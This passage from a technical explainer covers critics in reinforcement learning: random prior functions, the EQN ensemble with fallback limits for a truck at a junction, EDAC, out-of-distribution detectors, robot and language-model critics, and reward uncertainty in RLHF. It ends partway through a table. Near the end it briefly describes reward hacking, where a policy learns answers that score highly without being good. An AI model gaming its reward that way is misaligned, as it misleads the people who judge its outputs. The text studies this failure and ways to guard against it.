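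*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by giving each critic a second network that never learns:

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + βpₖ(s, a)

Here fₖ is the trainable network of critic k, pₖ is a network that keeps its random starting weights, and β scales the contribution of pₖ. Training adjusts fₖ until the sum matches the target. Suppose the target for a recorded action is 10, and the fixed parts of two critics contribute 3 and −4. The trainable parts learn to output 7 and 14, so both critics predict 10. In an unfamiliar state, the fixed parts might contribute −5 and 6, and the trainable parts have had no data from which to learn to compensate. If they still output 7 and 14, the critics predict 2 and 20.

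With random noise added to the training data, this procedure provably produces the spread that Bayesian statistics prescribes for linear models with normally distributed noise. The support for using it with neural networks comes from experiments.

Each critic also has to bootstrap from its own predictions. If a move earns no reward and leads to the situation in the table's second row, then with γ = 0.9 the five critics' separate targets have a variance of 0.81 × 58.8 = 47.6, so the uncertainty about the later state carries back to the earlier one. If all five critics trained towards one shared target, 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, their predictions would converge on 7.2 and the uncertainty would disappear.

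### When similar critics agree

Random priors make disagreement more likely in unfamiliar states, but they can't guarantee it. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) analyses how critics can agree about an action that none of them has learned. If the critics agree about a recorded action, the variance of their estimates for an action k units away in some direction is roughly k² times the variance of their slopes in that direction. When the slopes are alike, the critics still give similar estimates for actions far outside the data.

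In the machine example, suppose every critic assigns a value of 10 to the best recorded speed, and full speed is 8 units faster. Three critics with slopes of 0.95, 1 and 1.05 then estimate the value of full speed at 17.6, 18 and 18.4. The variance of these estimates is only about 0.1, although the true value is 2. Slopes of −1, 0 and 1 would give estimates of 2, 10 and 18, with a variance of about 43.

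Networks with the same design, data and loss can easily end up with similar slopes. On data from a simulated hopper, An and colleagues found that policies performed much worse when the critics' slopes were closely aligned. Many versions of KataGo gave looped groups the wrong value, so the members of an ensemble of them might well all have rated a losing position as winning.

Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-VI*, also note that the gap between two critics can't reveal an error they share. They add a fixed minimum to their measure of uncertainty, so it never falls to zero, even when the critics' outputs are identical. But because this minimum is the same for every state, it can't show which states have the shared error.

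### Ensemble Quantile Networks

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, combined random priors with IQN, which predicts the return at any requested quantile level τ. Their method, EQN, measures both spreads. Each critic outputs

Zₖ(s, a, τ) = fₖ(s, a, τ) + βpₖ(s, a, τ)

and training repeats four steps:

1. At the start of an episode, pick one critic at random and take the actions it rates highest until the episode ends.
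2. After every move, add the transition to each critic's own replay buffer with probability 0.5.
3. Draw a batch for each critic and build the targets from that critic's own quantiles and its own preferred next action.
4. Update the trainable network with the quantile Huber loss and leave the prior network alone.

After training, the agent finds the action with the highest mean over all critics and quantiles, then applies two tests to it:

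Var over τ of (mean over k of Zₖ) < σₐ²

Var over k of (mean over τ of Zₖ) < σₑ²

The first test limits the return spread and the second limits disagreement. If the action fails either test, a backup policy takes over. Suppose σₐ = 1.5 and σₑ = 1. The well-known gamble in the table fails the first test because 100 exceeds σₐ² = 2.25, and the action in the second row fails the second test because 58.8 exceeds σₑ² = 1.

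### A truck at a junction

Hoel and colleagues tested EQN in a traffic simulator, where a 12-metre truck has to cross a junction and give way to cars, some of them hidden from view. Once a second, the agent chooses to stop, cruise or go. It receives a reward of 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision or a near miss. The cars travel at up to 15 m/s and do not react to the truck, which makes collisions more common than in real traffic. The backup policy stops the truck if it can still halt before the junction, and otherwise follows the agent's choice.

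In one situation, a car approaches slowly behind another that has just turned off. The IQN agent chooses to go, because the second car will probably turn too. The lowest quantiles of its predicted return are negative, though, because there is a small chance of a collision. The variance of the predicted return is 12.0, so the agent's truck waits if the variance limit is below that. The critic's wide prediction is accurate here, and the agent can use it.

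The researchers trained each agent for 3 million steps with five random seeds and tested it on the same 1,000 new episodes. RPF in the table is an ensemble of ten ordinary critics with random priors, and EQN also has ten critics. The limits are standard deviations.

| Agent | Collisions | Mean crossing time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| RPF | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| IQN | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
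| IQN, return-spread limit 2 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| EQN | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN, return-spread limit 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN, return-spread limit 1 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| EQN, return-spread limit 1.5 and disagreement limit 1 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

With both limits, EQN had no collisions, but its average crossing took 48.9 seconds instead of 32.0. The return-spread limit alone cut collisions from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent and added 15.2 seconds. The disagreement limit then removed the remaining collisions and added another 1.7 seconds. Tightening the return-spread limit instead also removed them, but raised the average crossing time to 71.1 seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the critics still disagree about them.

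That last step is based on only three collisions, which is 0.3 per cent of 1,000 episodes. Even 1,000 episodes without a collision are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. A single IQN critic with a return-spread limit of 2 also had fewer collisions than EQN with its limit of 1.5, and crossed 8 seconds sooner. These results give only modest support for using an ensemble in familiar traffic.

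EQN without limits also had fewer collisions than IQN without limits. The warnings can't explain this, since neither agent used them. EQN may have benefited from averaging ten critics or from its different way of exploring during training.

### Faster cars than in training

To create unfamiliar states, Hoel and colleagues raised the cars' top speed in steps from 15 to 25 m/s. The truck started near the junction with a clear view, which removed most of the chance variation due to hidden cars. Without a disagreement limit, collisions rose sharply as the cars got faster. A strict limit kept collisions close to zero for RPF and stopped the increase for EQN. With RPF, however, the strict limit also led to more episodes in which the truck hadn't crossed after 100 seconds.

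The researchers ran this test only on the two ensemble methods, and they varied only the disagreement limit. We therefore don't know whether IQN's predicted return spread would also have widened when the cars were too fast. The study shows that disagreement can signal one kind of unfamiliar input, but it doesn't directly compare disagreement with return spread.

### Ensemble size, prior scale and cost

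In familiar traffic, the number of critics and the prior scale β had a limited effect on RPF. The collision rate was 3.0 per cent with three critics, 1.5 with ten and 1.9 with thirty. With ten critics, it was 3.0 per cent with no prior (β = 0), 1.5 at β = 300 and 1.8 at β = 1,000.

Ensemble size and the prior scale β mattered more when the cars were too fast. If either was too small, the critics' disagreement stayed below the limit and the danger went undetected. If β is too large, the trainable networks cannot easily cancel out the fixed ones. A builder who tests only in familiar conditions could therefore choose settings that produce good driving but poor warnings.

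The right values of β, σₐ and σₑ depend on the reward scale. Dividing every reward by ten makes the predicted returns and their standard deviations ten times smaller, so all three settings have to shrink by the same factor.

On a desktop computer, DQN took 12 hours to train, IQN 24, RPF 72 and EQN 96. Hoel and colleagues hadn't optimised their code and expect that these times could come down considerably.

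### Disagreement in the training target

EQN uses disagreement to decide when the trained agent should hand over control. An and colleagues use it earlier, in the training target for a fixed dataset. They start from SAC, which takes the lower of two critics' estimates, and extend the minimum to N critics. Leaving out SAC's bonus for varied behaviour, the target is

y = r + γ min Qⱼ(s′, a′)

with the minimum taken over the N critics. For the five critics that agree about the gamble, the minimum is 9.8, just 0.2 below their mean. For the five that disagree, it is −3, which is 11 below their mean. The minimum thus acts as a penalty that grows with disagreement, and it requires no estimate of the behaviour policy.

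The penalty grows slowly as critics are added. If the critics' estimates follow a bell curve, their minimum is on average 0.6 standard deviations below the mean with two critics, 2.5 with 100 and 3.0 with 500. On the hopper datasets where the critics' slopes were too similar, An and colleagues needed 200 to 500 critics.

Their improved method, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), adds a loss term that penalises each pair of critics for having similar slopes at recorded actions. With this term, fewer than 50 critics were enough on the hopper.

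The table gives the average score on 18 D4RL datasets and the computing resources used on one hopper dataset. The CQL results come from An and colleagues' own runs.

| Method | Average score | Time per 1,000 updates | Graphics memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC, two critics | 16.2 | 21.4 s | 1.3 GB |
| CQL | 73.7 | 38.2 s | 1.4 GB |
| SAC, up to 500 critics | 84.5 | 44.1 s | 5.1 GB |
| EDAC | 85.2 | 30.8 s | 1.8 GB |

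Two of these methods differ only in the number of critics, so the rise from 16.2 to 84.5 is strong evidence that taking the minimum over more critics prevents harmful overestimates. Varying the critics' slopes mainly reduces computation, although it mattered more when there was little data. On 5,000 recorded steps of people using a simulated hand to align a pen, the large SAC ensemble scored 9.5 and EDAC scored 52.1. On two harder tasks for the same hand, hammering a nail and moving a ball, both methods scored close to zero.

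EDAC's policies chose actions further from the data than CQL's did, because EDAC's penalty is small wherever its critics agree. Choosing such actions helps when the critics extrapolate correctly, but not when they make the same error.

### Where each use of disagreement helps

A penalty in the target keeps inflated values for untried actions from spreading to recorded states. A disagreement check at deployment can't undo this damage, because if every critic has learned 17.2 for a state that is worth 10, the critics agree and the action passes. But training targets contain only recorded states, so the penalty has little effect on value estimates for the unfamiliar states that the policy may later reach. The deployment check covers those states if a safe backup action exists.

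A builder could use both, but the same critics may not suit both jobs. EDAC trains all its critics towards one shared target, which hides uncertainty about later states, as in the example where five critics came to agree on 7.2. This does little harm during training, because taking the minimum across the critics has already lowered the target. But the critics may react too weakly to work well as an alarm.

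### Newer uses in training

*Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo and Woo, 2025) compares critics' whole distributions instead of their means. If one critic predicts 0 or 20 with equal chance and another predicts a guaranteed 10, their means are equal, so EQN's second test detects no disagreement even though at least one critic is wrong about the risk.

Yoo and Woo's method, MR-IQN, pools the quantiles of all the critics and measures how far each critic's distribution lies from the pool. The largest distance becomes the radius of a set of plausible return distributions. The actor learns to do well under the worst distribution in that set, while a second term keeps its actions close to recorded ones. When the critics disagree more, the set is larger and the policy is more cautious. In simulated finance and driving tasks, Yoo and Woo report 11.2 to 18.5 per cent less risk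 than the best earlier risk-sensitive offline method. An error that all the critics share wouldn't enlarge the set.

Zou and colleagues use disagreement between critics in online learning, where a method can search for a better next action than the policy proposes when it computes the target. Their method, CARE-VI, draws several candidate actions and ranks them by the average of two critics' estimates minus a penalty for the gap between those estimates. It keeps more candidates when the disagreement is large compared with the differences in score. A third critic helps choose among the remaining candidates and can lower the chosen action's value, but cannot raise it above the first two critics' average. The method then mixes this value into the ordinary target, with less weight when the critics' evidence conflicts.

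CARE-VI had the highest average return in all 12 combinations of three algorithms and four simulated robots, with three seeds each. Some leads were small, such as 8,512 against 8,487 on a four-legged robot. Removing the part that reduces the weight given to conflicting evidence lowered returns by 4.8 per cent on average, but by only 0.6 per cent with TD7, the newest of the three algorithms. The experiments measure returns in the training environments, so they don't show whether the critics' disagreement would identify unfamiliar states.

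### Critics as detectors

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) describes UARL, a method that trains an ensemble of critics on ordinary simulated data and on data from a simulator with altered physics. Each critic fits its target as usual on the ordinary data, but on the altered data the loss penalises it for matching its target.

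That penalty rewards critics for missing their targets, not for disagreeing with each other. Critics that all missed by the same amount in the same direction would satisfy it, so the method depends on random starting weights to make their errors differ in direction.

The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot, then widened the range of body masses in training to five and later ten times the normal mass. At each stage, they compared the critics' variance in runs with familiar and unfamiliar masses. UARL separated the two at every stage. After the first widening, EDAC separated them well, but after the second it rarely did. DARL, another ensemble method, separated them only before any widening. PBRL and RORL, which penalise uncertain actions during training, failed to separate them.

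These results are evidence that critics can support a good training penalty and still be poor at detecting unfamiliar states. They are weaker evidence that UARL is better, because its designers ran the comparison and the test altered mass, which UARL's training had also altered to provide examples of unfamiliar conditions. A broken joint or a faulty sensor would be a harder test.

Danesh and colleagues also used critic variance to decide whether a policy was ready for a real four-legged robot. They recorded ten runs of a safe default policy on the robot and computed the critics' variance on the recordings. For the first policy, trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the body, the variance exceeded the limit, although the policy walked steadily in simulation. After they widened the range to 3 kg and trained further, the variance fell below the limit. They made a similar adjustment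 for ground friction. The resulting policy then completed 60-second trials on three surfaces, including with a 3 kg load. These trials do not show whether the rejected policy would have failed.

### Cheaper signals

If dropout stays active after training, a single network gives a spread of predictions for the same input. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the dataset any number of times leaves this spread unchanged, so it can't distinguish a result seen once from the same result seen a thousand times. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) compares its own detector with several others and reports that UBOOD, which is based on dropout, could not detect unfamiliar conditions caused by random perturbations.

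Another option is to estimate how common a state is in the data, but the critic's value estimate can still be accurate for a rare state. For example, a new poster on the corridor wall makes the robot's camera image unusual without changing the return from going down.

A third kind of detector learns how the environment normally behaves and looks for departures from that behaviour. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of disturbance, including sensor noise, delayed observations and a stuck engine. It scored each detector by AUROC, here the chance that the detector rates a disturbed moment as more suspicious than an undisturbed moment at the same point in an episode. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

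| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean delay before the first alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error of a learned transition model | 0.874 | 271.9 steps |
| Simple statistics over recent steps | 0.839 | 49.2 steps |
| Rarity of the state (density estimate) | 0.730 | 163.1 steps |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 131.6 steps |

The ensemble in this test predicts the next state rather than the return, so its score doesn't carry over directly to critics. But like critics, it uses only the current state and action, so its disagreement doesn't reflect whether the actual next state differed from every prediction. It can therefore detect a stuck engine only after the engine has pushed the lander into unusual states. The transition-model detector compares its predictions with what happened, so it can detect the fault directly.

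The simple statistics, such as averages and trends over a short window, performed almost as well as the transition model. They are a sensible baseline for anyone considering a compute-heavy ensemble, although Mittag and colleagues tested only one policy in one environment and describe the experiment as a demonstration.

Detectors of this kind can also miss states that the critic misjudges. In Go, the rules determine the result of every move, so a model of the game could predict each next position perfectly even while KataGo's critic misjudged the loop. Finding such errors requires a signal about the value itself.

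### Setting the fallback threshold

The transition model was the best at ranking disturbed moments above undisturbed ones, but the slowest to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues set its alarm threshold at the highest score it gave on separate undisturbed data. Many disturbed moments scored higher than their undisturbed counterparts but stayed below that threshold. On average, the first alarm came 272 steps into the 334 that remained after a disturbance began.

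A lower threshold brings more false alarms. If set to catch 95 per cent of disturbed moments, the ensemble detector would also flag 64 per cent of undisturbed ones, and the transition model would flag 38 per cent. Even a threshold that 5 per cent of familiar steps exceed would trigger about 25 alarms in an ordinary 500-step episode. The builder can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row before responding, but this delays the response.

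*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that detector scores drift upwards during an episode even when nothing is wrong. Mittag and colleagues saw the same effect in several detectors, including ensemble disagreement. A limit based on the first few seconds may therefore cause false alarms later, so separate limits for different stages would be safer. These limits should be set using familiar data from outside the training set, because critics tend to agree most closely on examples they have already fitted.

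EQN has the advantage that the builder can change its limits after training. The other way to make IQN cautious, ranking actions by their worst outcomes, requires a new training run for each level of caution. Hoel and colleagues show with a small example that changing the level after training can lead to bad decisions. The critic predicts outcomes for an agent that keeps choosing actions by their average outcome, so its predictions include risks that a more cautious agent would later avoid.

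An alarm is also useful only while the backup policy still has a safe option. Hoel and colleagues' truck can stop before the junction if the alarm comes while there is still enough distance to brake. After that, the backup policy follows the agent's own choice, because always stopping could leave the truck in the middle of the junction.

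## Applying these choices to robots and language models

Builders of large systems have adopted distributional critics for racing cars, household robots and language models. They keep collecting new data during training, so their critics face fewer untried actions than a purely offline critic does. Their experiments mostly measure whether the finished policy wins races, folds shirts or solves problems. The most direct measurements of critic error on unfamiliar inputs come from a language-model critic that predicts a single number rather than a distribution.

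### Racing in Gran Turismo

Sony's agents for the racing game Gran Turismo learn with QR-SAC, a version of SAC whose critic predicts quantiles of the return instead of a single Q-value. Lee, Seno and colleagues used it to train an agent that drives from a 64 × 64 pixel camera image and readings of the car's own motion (*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, 2025). The critic predicts 32 quantiles. If they are placed at the usual midpoints, the lowest is at 1/64, so the critic can miss crashes that happen in fewer than one in 64 attempts.

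The agent learns off-policy. Twenty game consoles run recent copies of the policy in races and send their data to a replay buffer that holds 5 million samples. Each training target sums seven rewards and then adds the critic's prediction. With γ = 0.9896, that prediction has a weight of 0.9896⁷, or about 0.93, so most of any error in it carries over to the earlier state. But the buffer contains only the agent's own attempts, and the agent soon tries any manoeuvre that the critic overrates, which adds the actual outcome to the buffer.

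During training, the critic also receives privileged inputs that the actor never gets. They include 177 points along the edges of the track, covering about six seconds of driving, and the position, velocity and acceleration of up to 14 nearby cars. If one car hides another, the result of overtaking looks partly random from the camera image. Giving the critic both cars' positions removes much of that randomness. When Lee and colleagues withheld the privileged inputs, the agent failed to finish first in most test races.

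The actor drives without the critic, so the finished agent needs no outside instruments. But the critic would be hard to use as an alarm on a real car, because it needs the exact positions of the track edges and the other cars.

In the main tests, the agent started last on a grid of 20 and raced four laps against the game's built-in drivers. Lee and colleagues compared its winning margins with those of an expert player and a world champion, who each drove three races per track under the same conditions. They also compared it with a retrained version of GT Sophy, Sony's earlier agent, which receives exact positions. On a narrow Tokyo track, the agent had larger margins than all three. At Spa it matched GT Sophy and beat both players. At Sarthe it beat most of the champion's results but spent more time in contact with other cars.

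These are strong results on tracks and cars the agent had trained on. The ablations changed the critic's inputs, the actor's memory, the image augmentation and the network resets partway through training. None replaced the 32 quantiles with a single value, so the races don't show how much the quantile critic contributed.

### New opponents in a combat game

In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026) again used QR-SAC for Gran Turismo, and used a categorical critic for Horizon Forbidden West, a game about fighting animal-like machines. Their agents receive a requested style, such as saving tyres or fighting with traps, as an extra input.

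Off-policy learning lets the training program reuse each recorded transition for many styles. The designers know the reward formula for every style, so the program can compute the reward a transition from one style would have received under others. In the combat game, the program did this four times per transition, and performance dropped significantly without this step. For Gran Turismo, the researchers also divided the replay buffer by driving situation and sampled from every part, which gives rare situations more weight in training.

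In the combat game, the agent had trained against one enemy at a time, drawn from 19 types. The researchers then tested it on new types and on pairs:

| Opponent | Seen in training | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One Thunderjaw | Yes | 75% |
| Two Thunderjaws | No | 23% |
| One Specter Prime | Yes | 93% |
| Two Specter Primes | No | 33% |
| Stormbird | No | 89% |
| Tremortusk | No | 88% |
| Dreadwing | No | 95% |

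The policy coped well with single enemies of new types, including the Dreadwing, which flies, unlike any enemy in training. The low win rates against pairs are harder to interpret, because two enemies are more dangerous than one even for a perfect player. The drop could reflect the harder fight, bad decisions in an unfamiliar situation, or both. Win rates also don't show whether the critic predicted a win. The main ablations all used the categorical critic, so they don't isolate its contribution.

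### A robot critic that fits observed returns

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one built by the company Physical Intelligence and its training method, RECAP. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations. Then the robot practises a task, and during some attempts a human operator takes over to correct mistakes. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and the critic and policy train again on all the data for that task.

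RECAP's critic predicts how much longer the robot needs to finish its task. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a failed attempt adds a large penalty. RECAP rescales these returns to between −1 and 0 for each task, where 0 means the task is complete, and sorts them into 201 bins. The critic assigns a probability to each bin. Suppose, from some point in a task, half of the attempts took another 40 per cent of the maximum time and the other half failed. If a failure counts as −1, the correct prediction is a probability of 0.5 at −0.4 and 0.5 at −1, with a mean of −0.7.

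The critic trains with cross-entropy, as C51 does, but without bootstrapping. Its target is the bin containing the return the robot obtained by the end of the attempt. In the machine example, the target for records of the best speed would be 10, the return that followed, instead of 17.2. The critic doesn't take an action as input, so it never estimates the value of full speed.

Fitting observed returns has two drawbacks. If an attempt starts well but fails at the end, all its early steps get the failing return as their target, even if other attempts show how to finish from the same point. The critic also learns the value of the behaviour in its data, a mixture of human operators and earlier policies, rather than the value of the improved policy. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that an off-policy Q-function would be better in principle. They chose observed returns because they found the method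 "simple and highly reliable", and it still allowed a substantial improvement over imitation.

### From advantages to actions

RECAP uses the critic to judge recorded actions. During practice on a task, the advantage of an action is

A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(state 50 steps later) − V(current state)

where V is the mean of the critic's predicted distribution. Suppose the longest attempt has 10,000 steps, so 50 steps cost 0.005 after rescaling. If V rises from −0.40 to −0.38, the advantage is −0.005 + 0.02 = 0.015, because the robot progressed faster than expected. If the robot drops a cup and V falls to −0.60, the advantage is −0.205.

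The policy receives the advantage as a text label instead of a number. The program adds "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input for an action if the advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. About 40 per cent of the practice data usually exceeds the threshold, and operators' corrections always count as positive. The policy learns to imitate all the actions, good and bad, with their labels. When the robot is deployed, the policy receives the positive label.

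Suppose the robot used grip A in 80 per cent of the data and grip B in 20 per cent. If a quarter of the A examples and three-quarters of the B examples are positive, grip B makes up 0.15 / 0.35, or 43 per cent, of the positive examples. Under the positive label, the policy chooses B about twice as often as the robot did in the data. A grip that never occurs in the data has no positive examples to imitate, so this method, like IQL, keeps the policy close to recorded actions.

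The label also limits the effect of large critic errors, because an action gets the same label whether its advantage is slightly or far above the threshold. But an error can still put an action on the wrong side of the threshold. If the critic overestimates the value of a state, the actions that led there may be wrongly labeled as good.

Adding practice data more than doubled how many times per hour the robot successfully made espresso or folded varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

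Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same data with PPO and with weighted copying similar to IQL's. The policy trained with RECAP folded far more laundry per hour than either. All three methods used advantages from a critic, so this comparison supports RECAP's labelling method but gives little evidence about the critic's 201 bins or its use of observed returns.

The researchers plot the critic's estimates over individual episodes, and the estimates fall when the robot makes visible mistakes. The plots are a useful check, but they don't give an error rate. The robot also folded new laundry items in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. This is evidence about how the policy performs in an unfamiliar place, but it doesn't directly test the critic, because the policy doesn't use the critic after training.

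### Reward models and critics for language models

When a language model writes an answer, the state is the question plus the text so far, and each new token (a word or part of a word) is an action. The reward usually comes only when the answer is complete. In mathematics, a program can assign the reward by comparing the result with a known solution. For open-ended requests, many developers use a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score finished answers. A critic predicts the finished answer's score from an unfinished one.

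That prediction depends on which model finishes the answer. A half-written proof might have a value of 0.9 if a strong model continues it and 0.2 if a weak one does. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, asked GPT-5 to estimate an 8-billion-parameter model's chance of solving problems it had partly worked through. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.129, even when given information about the model's size and average success rate. A critic the same size as the model, trained for this task, had an error of 0.051.

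Errors in reward models and critics also have different effects. If training subtracts the critic's estimate from the final reward, a wrong estimate makes learning noisier but doesn't change its direction on average. If a reward model overrates long answers, training favours long answers, and even a perfect critic would predict the inflated scores.

PPO, a standard method, uses a critic to score individual tokens. Many developers now prefer methods without a critic, such as GRPO, which compares several complete answers to the same question and gives every token in an answer the same credit.

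### DVPO's quantile critic

Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *DVPO*, replaced PPO's ordinary critic with a distributional one. Three output heads on a shared network each predict 200 quantiles of the return, and DVPO averages them. It computes advantages with PPO's usual formula,

Aₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

except that each V and A is now a list of 200 quantile values. The setting λ controls how much the estimate relies on later rewards. The policy update uses the mean of the 200 advantages. Because the formula only adds, subtracts and multiplies by constants, this mean is the same advantage that an ordinary critic with the same means would give. The predicted spread can therefore help the policy only by changing which means the critic learns.

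The advantage estimate is also on-policy by design. DVPO generates new answers with the current policy in every training round, and its targets contain no maximum over next tokens. This avoids the main cause of overestimates in offline learning, so DVPO's success is weak evidence that the critic would estimate values reliably if trained on a fixed dataset from another policy.

The quantile loss is one of eight terms in the critic's training loss. Several of the others shape the tails, which are the 20 lowest and 20 highest quantiles. One term penalises a lower tail that is wider than the target's and an upper tail that is narrower. If the target's variance is 4 in both tails, this term penalises a predicted variance of 9 only in the lower tail and a predicted variance of 1 only in the upper tail. Zhu and colleagues want to dampen misleading low rewards while preserving signs that an answer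 could do very well. The predicted spread partly reflects these preferences, so it is a poor measure of how much outcomes vary by chance or how much data is missing.

Two other terms work against the safeguards for unfamiliar inputs. One penalises the critic only when its mean is below the target's mean. The other pulls the three heads towards agreement, which reduces the disagreement that could signal an unfamiliar state.

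### What DVPO's scores measure

Zhu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models with deliberately imperfect rewards. In the dialogue experiment, they ran reinforcement learning on conversations about everyday services, then tested the models on those and four other subjects, including healthcare and finance. The average score was 86.79 per cent for DVPO, 86.26 per cent for the model before reinforcement learning and 85.20 per cent for PPO. On the four new subjects alone, DVPO averaged 86.5 per cent, the model before reinforcement learning 86.1 per cent and PPO 85.5 per cent.

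DVPO leads the starting model by about half a point. With roughly 3,000 test conversations, the standard error of the difference is also about half a point if the outcomes are independent, so the lead could easily be due to chance. On healthcare, DVPO scored 87.67 per cent, below both the starting model and PPO.

The mathematics results are more favourable. The models trained on science questions, using majority votes among a model's own answers as labels, and then took four mathematics tests:

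| Method | Average accuracy in mathematics |
| --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 58.40% |
| PPO with an ordinary critic | 63.27% |
| PPO with the lowest of several value estimates | 60.74% |
| DVPO with only the basic quantile loss | 61.37% |
| Full DVPO | 66.48% |
| Full DVPO with 500 quantiles | 63.38% |
| Full DVPO with a risk setting of 0.05 instead of 0.1 | 61.82% |
| Full DVPO with a risk setting of 0.2 | 62.77% |

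With only the basic quantile loss, DVPO scored below PPO, so predicting quantiles wasn't enough to improve the results. The gain appeared when the researchers added the other terms, but halving or doubling the risk setting brought DVPO back below PPO. If the researchers picked the settings using these same tests, the score of 66.48 per cent is probably too high.

The tables report one score per method and no variation between training seeds. The average gives a test of 30 competition problems the same weight as one of 500 problems. DVPO's five-point lead over PPO on the 30-problem test amounts to one and a half problems. DVPO had a similar overall lead with a smaller model, 58.22 per cent to 54.68 per cent, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but repeated runs would be better evidence.

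The row for the lowest of several value estimates shows that pessimism didn't help here. That makes sense because on-policy training has less overestimation to correct. The heads may also make similar errors because they share most of their network.

In this experiment, "out-of-domain" means the policy answers questions on a new subject. The finished policy runs without its critic, so these scores don't measure the critic's accuracy on those questions.

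### A critic that reasons before it predicts

When an answer is either right or wrong, the probability of success determines the whole return distribution, as the probability of winning does in Go. If the probability of success is 0.7, DVPO's critic should place 60 of its quantiles at 0 and the other 140 at 1. Shan and colleagues instead tried to improve the estimate of that probability.

A conventional critic processes the text once and outputs a number. The critic in the GenAC method first writes an analysis of the partial solution and then gives a score from 0 to 10, which the program divides by ten. The prompt includes the size of the model being trained and its recent success rate. Like the policy input of a functional critic, this information helps the critic adjust its scores as the model improves.

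The researchers trained the critic with the reward

1 − (r − v)²

where v is its estimate and r is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of success is 0.7, an estimate of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while an estimate of 1 earns only 0.70. Like RECAP's critic, this one learns from final outcomes instead of its own later predictions.

Shan and colleagues argue that some value functions require more sequential computation than a network of any practical size can do in one pass. Their theory shows that such functions exist, but not that ordinary mathematics problems produce them. In an experiment with critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each trained with ten random seeds, the conventional critics made similar errors at every size, while the generative critics' errors shrank as model size increased.

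To test both kinds on unfamiliar problems, the researchers had the model finish each partial solution several times and used its average success as the true value. The training problems came from DeepScaleR, and the other sets are progressively less similar to them.

| Test problems | Distribution shift | Error, conventional critic | Error, generative critic | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
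| DeepScaleR, held out | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH500, easier mathematics | Mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024, harder mathematics | Moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA, science | High | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's relative advantage was larger on all three unfamiliar sets, though it didn't grow at every step. The absolute gap was widest on MATH500.

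Both critics had smaller errors on AIME 2024 than on familiar problems, but they may not have been better at telling good solutions from bad ones. If the model fails nearly all the hard problems, a critic that always predicts a low chance of success will have a small error. Comparing each critic with a constant guess would show how much of its accuracy comes from recognising good and bad solutions.

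A ranking test is more informative about that. The critics had to pick the best of eight possible next parts of a solution. The generative critic succeeded only 33 per cent of the time and the conventional one 20 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing.

The benefit to the trained model was smaller than the reduction in critic error. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 51.90 per cent with GenAC, 50.39 per cent with a conventional critic and 50.22 per cent with GRPO. GenAC's advantage was also clear in repeated runs, but each training iteration required about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO.

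This is good evidence that a more expressive critic can generalise better to new kinds of problems. It doesn't cover solutions found by deliberately searching for ones the critic overrates, which is the kind of input that defeated KataGo.

### Distributions in place of reward scores

Training a language model against a reward model amounts to such a search. The policy can learn to produce answers that score highly without being good, a failure called reward hacking. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) propose that a reward model should output a probability distribution p over the reward for each answer. This distribution is meant to be wide where the reward model lacks knowledge, unlike a critic's return distribution, which describes randomness in the return.

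Standard training maximises the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and a reference model. It needs one number per answer, so Hahami and colleagues ask which number should represent the distribution. They imagine an adversary who replaces p with another distribution Q to minimise

E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p)

The adversary wants low rewards but pays for moving away from p. The best choice is to multiply the probability of each reward r by e^(−r/β) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Substituting this into the expression gives the effective reward

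r̃ = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is μ − σ²/(2β). It approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest possible reward as β approaches zero. The formula therefore connects three existing rules for ensembles of reward models: taking the average, taking the minimum, and subtracting a multiple of the variance.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 3 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 2.2.

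| β | Exact effective reward | Normal approximation |
| --- | --- | --- |
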